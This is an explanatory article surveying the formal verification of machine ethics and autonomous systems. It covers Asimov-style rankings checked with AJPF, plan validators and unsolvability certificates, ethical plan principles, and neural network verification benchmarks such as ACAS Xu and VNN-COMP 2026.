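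Bremner and colleagues took their ranking from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and the robot's own survival third. The laws are well known and easy to put in order, though the researchers did not recommend them as a real code of ethics.

The experiments used two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human. The ethical robot avoided a dangerous object when it had chosen the destination itself, but went to the object when the "human" ordered it to. When the "human" walked towards danger, the ethical robot intercepted it, even if the ethical robot was under orders. Its simulator estimated the walking time incorrectly, so the robot approached from the side instead of waiting in the human's path. It still arrived in time because it repeated the process about once a second. The paper reports one representative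 trial of each experiment, out of several.

Bremner and colleagues then translated the agent's Python code automatically into a model for AJPF. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and checking each property took less than a minute. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. AJPF was trying every combination of comparison results, including circular ones in which the first task is safer than the second, the second safer than the third, and the third safer than the first. The agent picks nothing in these circular cases, so AJPF also reported that the robot might never choose a task.

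Distances cannot form a circle like this, so Bremner and colleagues configured AJPF to exclude circular comparisons and supported this assumption with informal proofs. The model then had 1,708,076 states, and checking each of the three properties based on Asimov's laws took between 64 and 76 hours. Adding a third option multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with the impossible cases excluded.

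Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough because the planner suggests three. In the rescue experiments, however, the agent compared five tasks: the three interception points and the two objects that the controller had proposed. The result for three tasks is encouraging because the agent compares tasks in pairs, using the same rules for each pair, but it does not prove the same for five.

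The proof also omits the distances that count as dangerous. In most of the experiments, the robot considered a human in danger if a task would bring them within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object. In the last experiment, the researchers reduced this to 1 metre and added a rule that favoured waiting longer at the interception point, and the robot then stopped the human much closer to the object. AJPF received only the results of comparisons, such as "the first task is safer", so the same proof would hold if the distance were one centimetre. Bremner and colleagues point out that these thresholds are part of the robot's ethics and that anyone can read them in the program, but someone still has to judge whether they are right.

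### Changing the ranking with the context

The robot in these experiments ranks its laws in the same order everywhere, but in 2021 Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and Fisher described a system called Juno that can change its values as circumstances change. In Dennis's slides, an ethical reasoner is a function that takes a situation, the available actions and an "ethical encoding", which is a set of rules or values, and returns the actions it allows or recommends. A context specification pairs a condition with a change to the encoding. In the smart home, for example, people being able to see has a value of 0 in one context and 2 in another.

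Keeping the encoding separate lets engineers check the reasoner once and then change the values. It does not tell them whether the values and the reasoner will produce sensible results together, which was the trouble with the home that would not evacuate. Juno's version of double effect allows an action only if it passes five tests:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
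3. At least one of its intended consequences is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The plan to turn on the lights and evacuate easily passes the fifth test, since −1 for the lights and +10 for people's safety add up to 9. It fails the fourth test because the program calculates what would happen without each bad consequence, and without the lights nobody could see to leave.

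Dennis and Fisher discuss only the fourth test, but in their paper's simplified model the plan also fails the second and third. It fails the second because the model lists "lights on" as an intended consequence with a value of −1. It fails the third because the only other intended consequence, people leaving the house, has no positive value. Their proposed repair treats the cost of electricity as a later effect of the lights, which would fix the second and fourth tests but not the third. The house would still reject the evacuation plan, even in daylight, until someone listed people's safety as an intended result. The full program may not have this gap. The gap is easy to miss when reading even a model of a few lines, but a check that the house always evacuates in a fire would keep failing until someone fixed it.

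### Separate evidence for separate concerns

A simulator can predict whether a robot will hit someone, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the robot will humiliate that person or reveal something private to their family. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed a system in which several "evidential reasoners" each assess one ethical feature of the situation, using whatever method suits it, and an arbiter then makes the decision using explicit rules. Later work by Cardoso and colleagues has separate reasoners for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness.

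Dennis and Fisher's example of a home-support robot shows why the evidence might have to come from different sources. If the owner lights a cigarette, a safety reasoner would report a risk to health. But people have a right to smoke in their own homes, as long as they know the risks. Dennis and Fisher suggest that the robot should find out whether the owner knows the risks and, if so, leave the owner alone from then on. The robot has to ask, because no simulation would supply that information.

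Engineers could verify the arbiter in the same way as Ethan's agent, by giving it every combination of reports. They could then check each reasoner separately, with tests for one and a proof for another. But the reasoners' task is harder. The designers of Arkin's governor made the "major assumption" that the weapon could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, and their case studies supplied the facts in advance. Dennis and Fisher found that the other systems they surveyed also gathered evidence in very simple ways or received it ready-made. A reasoner that judges dignity from a camera and a microphone would almost certainly need a learned component, and even a verified arbiter would act on that component's mistakes.

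### What can be proved when experts disagree

In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about whether to divert it, and their answers to related cases change with small differences in the wording. This complicates verification, because engineers cannot prove that a system always does the right thing if nobody can specify what that is.

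Dennis and Fisher respond by separating two kinds of property. The first is that the program correctly applies the ethical theory its designers gave it, which usually means always choosing the option the theory counts as least bad. The proofs about Ethan's ranking and the consequence engine are of this kind. Engineers can prove such a property without agreeing with the theory, so a proof doesn't rule out a bad theory, such as one that puts avoiding scratched paint above saving human life.

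The second kind concerns particular scenarios where people agree on the answer. Philosophers who disagree about the trolley problem can still agree that an aircraft should land in an empty field if it can reach one. The scenarios can be general. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the smart home always evacuated in a fire, regardless of the time of day or any other condition. The slides add a category of "sanity checks", which cover legal limits and safety concerns that should override everything else.

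The reversed ranks in the 2013 brake-failure listing show why both kinds of check are necessary. If engineers took the ranking from the program and proved that the agent follows it, the proof would succeed even though the agent would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. If they checked that the agent never does this when it can turn left, AJPF would immediately report a violation.

Scenarios, like stored plans, are limited to what someone has thought of, but engineers can reuse them. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns its users' values over time and stores them as explicit rules. After each change, it could rerun a standard set of scenarios and flag any preference that conflicts with ordinary ethics. For example, a home robot might learn that its owner hates being woken at night. Before adopting this as a rule, it would check that it would still wake the owner for a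 fire.

*Formal Raising*, by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, proposes ethical verification throughout an AI's development. It describes a program that compares two actions much as Ethan does, counting violations at each priority level from the top down. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Protecting life has a priority of 100 and truthfulness 50, so the program recommends a false answer but still records the lie as a violation. Designers can also mark rules as "hard". The program rejects an action that breaks a hard rule if another action breaks none.

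So far this is a proposal with a small demonstration program, and Drechsler and Plump have not used it to train a model. The program works from yes-or-no descriptions of each action, such as whether it endangers life, which people wrote by hand. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision may still be wrong if the description is wrong, for instance if it classes a manipulative message as harmless. For a chatbot, other software would have to produce the descriptions from a conversation, which is at least as hard as labelling a route across an airfield.

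The proposal does handle ties better than Ethan. If two actions violate the same number of rules at every level, as the road and the field with power lines do in the 2016 labels, the program reports that its rules do not settle the choice. The system can then ask a person, add more rules or use a criterion unrelated to ethics. There may be time to ask a person when an aircraft is low on fuel, but not when it is rolling down a runway without brakes. In that case the system has to use the unrelated criterion, which is also how the robot on the grid ended up in the far corner.

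## Checking the plans and the planner

The proofs about Ethan's ranking assume that the planner's plans would work and that the planner has not missed a better one. The first assumption is easy to check, but the second is very hard to check and matters more when someone asks whether the aircraft had to hit anything.

### What a planner takes in and returns

A classical planner needs an initial state, a list of actions and a goal. The state is a set of facts, and any fact not in the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The planner returns a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, or reports that none exists. Engineers usually write these inputs in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

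Suppose the aircraft with failed brakes is on the runway, rolling, with its engines on. The goal is to be on the grass and stopped, and the model contains three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut engines | engines on | engines off | engines on |
| Turn left | on runway, rolling | on grass, lights broken | on runway |
| Roll out | on grass, rolling, engines off | stopped | rolling |

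The planner proposes "cut engines, turn left, roll out". A validator, which is a program that checks plans, simulates it one step at a time:

1. The engines are on, so the aircraft can cut them. It is now on the runway, rolling, with its engines off.
2. It is on the runway and rolling, so it can turn left. It is now on the grass, rolling, with its engines off and the runway lights broken.
3. It is on the grass and rolling with its engines off, so it can roll out. It is now on the grass and stopped, with the lights still broken.

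Both goal facts hold at the end, so the plan is valid. If the planner had put "cut engines" last, the check would have failed at "roll out", because the engines would still have been on. The broken lights do not affect the plan's validity, since the goal does not mention them.

The validator checked four states, but a planner may have to search far more, because a model with 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion possible states. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

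### Programs that check plans

VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox introduced in 2004, is the best-known validator. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) argues for using validators because they should be simple enough for people to inspect, and so less likely to contain mistakes than the planner.

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that the plan validator VAL could confuse two different facts if their names were identical when run together, as "carp ark" and "car park" are. They used this bug to build examples in which VAL accepted plans that did not work. VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 problems from planning competitions. INVAL, a validator written to follow the definition of PDDL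 more closely, never finished on some problems.

Abdulaziz and Lammich built a validator in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They first wrote a mathematical definition of a valid plan in about 50 lines. The same job takes 224 lines of code in VAL and 163 in INVAL. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the definition does. To trust the validator, a reader has to understand the definition but not the faster program.

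The verified validator was about as fast as VAL on most of the 27 competition domains tested, and on 23 of them its slowest check took less than 0.05 seconds. That is fast enough to check a new plan just before an aircraft follows it. The proof does not cover the code that reads the input file, so a mistake there could still make the validator check the wrong problem.

Researchers had used competition problems for years without finding the bug that made VAL accept bad plans. Simulated flights had similarly failed to reveal the Executive's fuel bug.

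Real actions also take time and can overlap. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) give the example of two robots that start picking up the same block at once. The block is there when each robot starts, so a validator that checked only this condition would let both end up holding it. The definition of a valid plan therefore has to forbid interfering actions from starting or ending at the same instant. Abdulaziz and Koller had to settle such questions before they could verify a validator for temporal plans, and PDDL does not always have one agreed answer. For example, validators differ on what it means for an object to belong to "either" of two types, so Abdulaziz and Lammich left that feature out.

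### Showing that no harmless plan exists

After the accident, an investigator would want to know whether the aircraft could have stopped without hitting anything. If the planner reported that it could not, a validator can't check that result, because it works by simulating a plan and there is none.

In 2017, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert developed certificates for planners that find no plan. The planner outputs a certificate showing why no plan exists, and a separate program checks it. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) describes the simplest kind, a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. If such a set exists, the system can never reach the goal.

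Suppose the aircraft can only turn left into the lights, turn right into the member of staff or continue straight into the manned aircraft. The goal is to stop without hitting anything. The certificate could be the set containing the initial state and every state in which the aircraft has hit something, none of which is a goal state. Each of the three moves leads from the initial state to a collision, and no action can undo a collision, so no sequence of actions leaves the set and the harm was unavoidable.

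The checker can use a formula to describe every state in which the aircraft has hit something, instead of listing what may be billions of states. This only helps when a short formula exists. Some unsolvable problems have no short certificate of any kind, unless NP and PSPACE, two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different, turn out to be the same. Wang and Abdulaziz write that in practice certificates are usually exponentially long unless someone has designed them very carefully.

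The same idea can show that a harmful plan was the least harmful one. If breaking the lights has a harm score of 1, hitting the person 100 and hitting the manned aircraft 1,000, the left turn scores 1 because it breaks only the lights. To show that this is the lowest possible score, engineers need the plan and a proof that no other plan scores lower. Nicodemus counts three certificate systems for such claims.

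For problems with time limits, Wang and Abdulaziz translate the planning problem into timed automata, the kind of model that Kamali and colleagues used for vehicle platoons. A model checker searches for a plan. If no plan exists, it outputs a certificate, which a verified program checks. They also proved the translation correct, because otherwise the certificate might be about a different problem. However, they used a simpler definition of a timed plan than Abdulaziz and Koller did, and have yet to prove that the two definitions agree.

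A claim that no plan exists is more sensitive to missing actions in the model than a plan is. A valid plan depends only on the actions it contains, so it stays valid if the engineers forgot to model some other action. A certificate that no plan exists depends on the full set of modelled actions, so a missing action can make it wrong. If the engineers left out reverse thrust, a certificate that the aircraft cannot stop would pass every check, even though the aircraft might have been able to stop.

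### Proving the planner itself correct

Certificates leave the planner unverified, and it may fail to find a plan or a certificate in time. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) took a more ambitious approach and verified most of a planner.

Abdulaziz and Kurz's planner turns the question "is there a plan of at most k steps?" into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds some, a decoder turns them back into a plan. If not, the planner tries a larger k. Abdulaziz and Kurz proved in Isabelle/HOL that every solution decodes into a valid plan, and that the formula has a solution whenever a plan of at most k steps exists. A plan validator cannot establish the second result. That result only covers plans of up to k steps, but earlier verified work gives upper limits on how long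 the shortest plan can be. Combining the planner with those limits and a SAT solver that other researchers have verified could produce a fully verified planner.

Abdulaziz and Kurz then compared their formulas with those of Madagascar, an established planner of the same type. In at least 16 problems about planetary rovers, Madagascar's formula had no solution even though a plan of the permitted length existed. A planner with this fault could report to Ethan's agent that no harmless route exists when one does. The agent would then choose a harmful route even though its ranking worked correctly, and AJPF would not detect the error.

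The verified program took about ten times as long to produce its formulas. Within a 30-minute limit, the solver handled 358 solvable formulas about deliveries from the verified program and 986 from Madagascar. On one set of transport problems, it handled 2 and 78. The difference came from the time taken to produce the formulas, since the solver was faster on the verified program's formulas once it had them. Such a delay could be fatal on a runway, so the verified planner is probably more useful before the flight as a reference for testing a faster planner, which is also how Madagascar's fault was found.

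### Judging a whole plan by an ethical principle

A correct planner returns a plan that reaches the goal, but the plan may do harm along the way. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel assign each action and fact a value, negative for bad and positive for good, so that a program can test a plan against an ethical principle. They judge whole plans because a step that looks bad in isolation may be necessary for a much better result later.

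They formalise six principles. The table applies them to the three routes on the runway, where the goal is to keep the manned aircraft intact. The values are invented: +10 if the manned aircraft is intact and −10 if not, +5 if the member of staff is unharmed and −5 if not, −1 for broken lights, and 0 for steering.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Permissible routes | Difficulty of checking |
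|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action in it is bad in itself | all three | easy |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable outcome has a higher total value | left | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not avoid any harm in the outcome | straight on | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any harm in the outcome | none | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm is a means to the goal | all three | co-NP-complete |
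| Double effect | it passes the five tests that Juno uses | left, right | co-NP-complete |

The left turn passes the utilitarian test because its total of 14 is the highest available. It fails "do no harm" because the lights would have survived if the aircraft had not turned. Continuing straight passes "do no harm" because the aircraft does nothing, and the principle covers only harm caused by the agent's own actions. The Asimovian principle also forbids failing to prevent harm. All three routes fail it because each leads to a collision that a different route would have avoided.

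The principle of double effect allows the aircraft to turn right and hit a person, because hitting him is not a means of saving the manned aircraft and the values still add up to 5. The principle only requires a positive total, so a program that used it would still need something like Ethan's ranking to prefer the left turn.

Lindner and colleagues point out that Ethan's ranking does not distinguish harm as a side effect from harm as a means. Suppose the aircraft turned left because the runway light posts would slow it down. Ethan would give the plan the same rank because the damage would be the same, but the principle of double effect would now forbid it.

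The difficulty of each check depends on what the program has to compare. A deontological check reads through the plan once. A "do no harm" check may have to try leaving out every combination of actions, or about a million combinations for a plan of 20 actions. Leaving out one action at a time is not enough, because two actions can have the same effect. If someone switches on a lamp and lights a candle, the room stays bright unless both actions are removed. Utilitarian and Asimovian checks are as hard as planning itself because they have to consider what every other plan could achieve.

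These are worst cases, and a plan for a runway may have only three or four steps. A more practical problem is that the principles about harm and utility apply only to the final state. A plan that injures someone and then gets them treated could pass as harmless, unless the engineers add a fact such as "someone was injured" that stays true once it becomes true.

### When every plan fails the test

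In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues test principles on a robot in a burning office. The robot can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department, in any order. Anyone it does not evacuate immediately will be injured, and the building suffers more damage the longer the fire burns.

If the engineers treat safety and damage as equally important, a rule against causing new harm permits only plans that begin with the evacuation, and a rule requiring the robot to remove existing harm permits only plans that begin with putting out the fire. A rule that combines the two permits no plan. When Limarga and colleagues put safety first and used damage to choose among the remaining plans, a utilitarian rule required the robot to evacuate everyone and then put out the fire. This is close to how Ethan's ranking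 works.

Their rules also permit any harm that occurs in every available plan. This is sensible if the planner has listed every possible plan. But if the planner on the aircraft returned only the right turn, the rule against new harm would permit hitting the member of staff, since every plan on the list does so. Adding the left turn to the list would make the right turn impermissible. The ethical verdict therefore depends on whether the list is complete, and completeness is the hardest property to certify.

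In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) express values in temporal logic, so a value can cover the whole course of a plan and not only its final state. In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous.

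The robot's most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. The designers then decide where to rank its goal of arriving on time. If the goal comes last, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, they can rank the goal above not being annoying, and the robot uses the horn, though never near the theatre. Grandi and colleagues recommend that designers never rank the goal above the rule against danger, a restriction on one number that engineers can easily check.

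Comparing two plans in this system is quick, but determining whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The framework assumes that each action has one certain result and that nothing else in the hospital changes. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried it on a robot.

### Checking a path against everything others may lawfully do

Other road users move, and a plan such as "turn left" leaves out the exact path, which may decide whether the car hits someone. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) addresses both problems with software that checks each path the planner proposes while the car is driving. The software calculates every place other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules, rather than predicting what they will probably do. The car may follow a path only if the path avoids all those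 places and the software has also found a safe way to abandon it.

Suppose a car needs four seconds to turn left across the path of an oncoming car 50 metres away. The oncoming car is doing 8 metres per second, so a planner that expects it to keep that speed would allow a little over six seconds. But the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour, or about 14 metres per second, and at that speed the other car would arrive in 3.6 seconds. The check rejects the turn. (It would arrive slightly later if it had to accelerate first, and a more careful calculation would include this.)

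Pek and colleagues tested their method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when they gave it a planner that ignored other road users. The safety of the paths therefore did not depend on how good the planner was.

The check guarantees that the car will not cause an accident as long as other people obey the rules. The guarantee does not cover a speeding oncoming driver, or a pedestrian thrown into the lane by another vehicle. It also relies on the car being able to perform its escape manoeuvre, usually braking. An aircraft without brakes may have no such manoeuvre.

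### Language models as planners

A language model can write a plan from a plain description of a situation, without anyone programming a search. But it may write "roll out" before "cut engines", because the way it generates text doesn't guarantee that each action's preconditions hold. A validator is useful here because, if it rejects the plan, it can report which action failed and why, as Abdulaziz and Lammich's does, and the model can then try again.

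If a model produces a valid plan 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts will produce at least one valid plan about 94% of the time. In practice, a model that misinterprets the problem may well repeat its mistake. The validator rejects every invalid plan, so the model's errors lead to delay or to no plan, but not to a plan that breaks the stated rules.

Zheng and colleagues recommend this division of labour for machines that use large AI models. The model acts as an assistant, and independent tools check its output wherever engineers can state formally what counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues also propose using such models to help build the description of the world that the planner works from, which is riskier. If a language model wrote the table of actions for the runway and omitted "engines off" from the preconditions for rolling out, the validator would accept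 a plan to roll out with the engines on. They therefore want engineers to check generated specifications for consistency, trace them to the system's requirements and compare them with the system's actual behaviour.

### When the model of the actions is wrong

The comparison with actual behaviour is hardest in exceptional cases. On some aircraft the same hydraulic system powers the brakes and the nose-wheel steering. If that system has failed, the aircraft cannot turn left, but the table of actions requires only that the aircraft be rolling on the runway before it turns. The validator would accept the plan, the planner's proof of correctness would still hold, and the aircraft would continue straight towards the manned aircraft.

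Engineers can compare the model with thousands of ordinary landings and well-documented turns with working hydraulics, but a turn after a particular combination of failures may never have happened. The initial state can also be wrong, as in the Cruise crash, where the software had no record of the pedestrian under the car.

Software can compare the predicted state with the sensor readings after each step and request a new plan if they differ. On the runway, it would detect that the aircraft had not turned. But this might take two seconds, and at 30 metres per second the aircraft would cover 60 metres in that time. The new plan would still come from a model in which the steering works, unless the model had also been corrected.

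## Verifying learned components before they are used

An engineer can find a missing precondition in a planner's table of actions by reading the table. A neural network has no such table, so engineers have to reason about its arithmetic to prove something about it. They choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, then try to show that every input in X gives an output in Y. For a network that sets an aircraft's taxiing speed, X might contain every combination of readings in which a person is within 20 metres, and Y every speed below 2 metres per second.

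### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two of them, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ can be anything from −1 to 1:

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the output must always be below 3. Testing the four extreme combinations of inputs gives 2, 2, 0 and 0, which all meet the requirement, but infinitely many other inputs remain untested.

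Bound propagation covers all the inputs by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 2, and the total is at most 4. This bound neither proves nor refutes the requirement. It is too loose because it treats the neurons as unrelated. They can't both output 2 at once, because the first does so only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1.

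A better method keeps track of the inputs. For any sum z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Adding this bound for the two neurons cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This narrowly falls short, because the output has to be *below* 3.

Case splitting finishes the proof. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise, and once we know which neurons are on, the network is an ordinary linear formula:

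| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, so the requirement holds. A verifier would need only three cases, because when the first neuron is off, the simple range for the second already limits the output to at most 2. Most leading tools likewise calculate bounds, split a neuron if the bounds are too loose, and calculate again.

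Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds avoid most of this work by showing that many neurons are always on or always off for the inputs in X. But the problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast on every network.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that treats a network as a set of linear constraints and splits a neuron into separate cases only when it cannot satisfy the constraints otherwise. They tried it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five options, which are four turns and "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is necessary. The network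 advises whichever option has the lowest score. One property they checked was that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

Researchers have used these networks as a standard test ever since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates bounds but never splits, completed only 54 of the 139 proofs, so splitting makes a large difference even on small networks.

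The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. The best results on four sets of problems show how much the difficulty varies:

| Problem set | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
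| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The people who set the problems choose how hard to make them, so the overall share does not show how many real networks engineers could verify. The team behind the photograph problems removed those that a simple method could prove, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of the 60 certified-training problems after more than 16 minutes on each. Progress from one year to the next is also hard to measure, because the number of problem sets changes. The main track had 16 in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 24 in 2026.

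Network size is also a poor guide to what verifiers can do. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it involve changing only a single pixel. The organisers' problems include two transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only about 70,000 parameters each. The team that proposed them had to shrink them so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Zheng and colleagues consider direct verification of large general-purpose models severely limited by the models' size and the lack of specifications.

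### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program, so it can contain bugs. The competition's rules deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty in the main track. The winner had one penalty, another tool had 94, and a third had 955. These counts include counterexamples that a tool failed to supply properly, which expl
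 much of the 955. The counts therefore don't measure how often tools "proved" something false.

There could also be more false proofs than anyone knows, because the organisers do not have the correct answer for most problems. They catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two teams therefore contributed problems designed to expose mistakes, including networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

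Trust is a more pressing question for Vibecheck, the tool that came second, because its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, but few people would want to approve an aircraft based on results from a program written largely by a language model. Ladner and colleagues suggest a better solution as a long-term goal, which is for tools to output a proof that a separate program can check, much like the certificates for planners that find no plan.

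Even a verifier without bugs can prove a property of a network that differs slightly from the one on the aircraft, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors matter in practice by finding inputs that violated a verifier's robustness guarantees.

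Engineers can deal with much of the rounding error by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, state that it accounts for rounding this way when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also require a margin between a network's output and its limit. The network with two neurons never exceeds 2 and its limit is 3, so a rounding error of 0.0001 is harmless, but a classifier that is almost undecided between "person" and "post" has no such margin. The rounding allowance also has to cover the hardware and software used in flight. The competition illustrates this, because its organisers test every counterexample on one fixed version of the software and acknowledge that a borderline counterexample might fail on another version.

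### Proved, and still unsafe

Many of the competition's problems concern robustness. X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that keep the same label. If a network mislabels the legs of a mechanic under a van as a tyre, a proof of robustness shows that it will keep making that mistake when the light changes very slightly. X can also be tiny, as in one set of problems about indoor robots that covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

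The ACAS Xu properties cover larger and more meaningful regions, but they still concern one piece of advice at a time. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and a network alternates between advising a left turn and a right turn every second. The network satisfies the property that it must not advise "clear of conflict" in this situation, but the aircraft flies more or less straight into the intruder.

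Bak and Tran (2022) investigated whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. They divided the possible positions and movements of the two aircraft into small cells and worked backwards from a collision to see which starting points could lead to one. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Collisions still occurred in some cases, and Bak and Tran confirmed this with the original networks. The result shows that years of proofs about individual outputs had not checked whether the system achieves its main purpose of preventing collisions. The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that today's collision-avoidance systems are unsafe.

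### Following the loop

Closed-loop reachability checks the network together with the machine it controls. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly comparison of tools for this, with four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026. In one benchmark, a network controls a car's acceleration while the car in front brakes. The two cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart, and the network updates its command every tenth of a second. A verifier proceeds as follows:

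1. It starts with the whole set of possible positions and speeds.
2. It calculates bounds on the commands the network could give for that set.
3. It uses the equations of motion to calculate every state the cars could reach in the next tenth of a second.
4. It checks that the gap is still safe throughout this set, then returns to step 2 with the new set.

Five seconds of driving take 50 rounds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified this benchmark in about three seconds.

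Every round uses bounds that are slightly too wide, and the excess can grow. If each round widened the set by 10% more than necessary, after 50 rounds it would be about 117 times as wide as it should be. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's set of possible states grew so fast that the tool could neither verify the case nor find a violation. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after its developers shrank the range of each starting value to 40% of its original width. With four such values, this covers less than 3% of the original starting region. CORA verified 14 of 23 cases (including the one with the smaller starting region), found violations in seven and left two unresolved.

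Five of the seven violations come from a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The intruder is about 130 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards it. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA's developers tried four rates of descent and two kinds of pilot response, one of medium strength and one that brings the aircraft as close together as the advice allows:

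| Rate of descent (feet per second) | Medium response | Least helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | violation |
| 25.5 | violation | violation |
| 28.5 | violation | violation |

At 28.5 feet per second, no advice from the networks could have prevented a violation. Even with the strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder is only about 93 feet above it two seconds later. At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on the pilot. The requirement is also stricter than avoiding a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. A closed-loop violation is therefore a reason to investigate whether the fault lies in the network, the pilot model, the starting conditions or the requirement.

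Zheng and colleagues argue that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. Farrell and colleagues' case studies include an attempt to do this for an underwater vehicle. Its engineers verified both the networks that interpret sonar and parts of the closed loop, and they used reachability calculations during missions to allow for uncertainty about the sea.

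### Putting a camera in the loop

Sonar and cameras make closed-loop proofs much harder. The verifier needs a formula for everything that happens between one command and the next input. For ACAS Xu, the equations of motion are enough. For an aircraft that steers by camera, the formula would have to describe how the runway looks from every position and in every kind of light.

Engineers can replace the camera with a second network. Ladner and colleagues include an example in which the controller steers a taxiing aircraft. An image generator produces a picture of the runway from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The controller receives this picture as its input. The verifier treats both networks as one, so X has four dimensions instead of thousands. However, a proof covers only pictures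 the generator can produce. Two numbers may be enough to represent shadows and skid marks, but a person on the runway will appear only if the generator learned to draw one.

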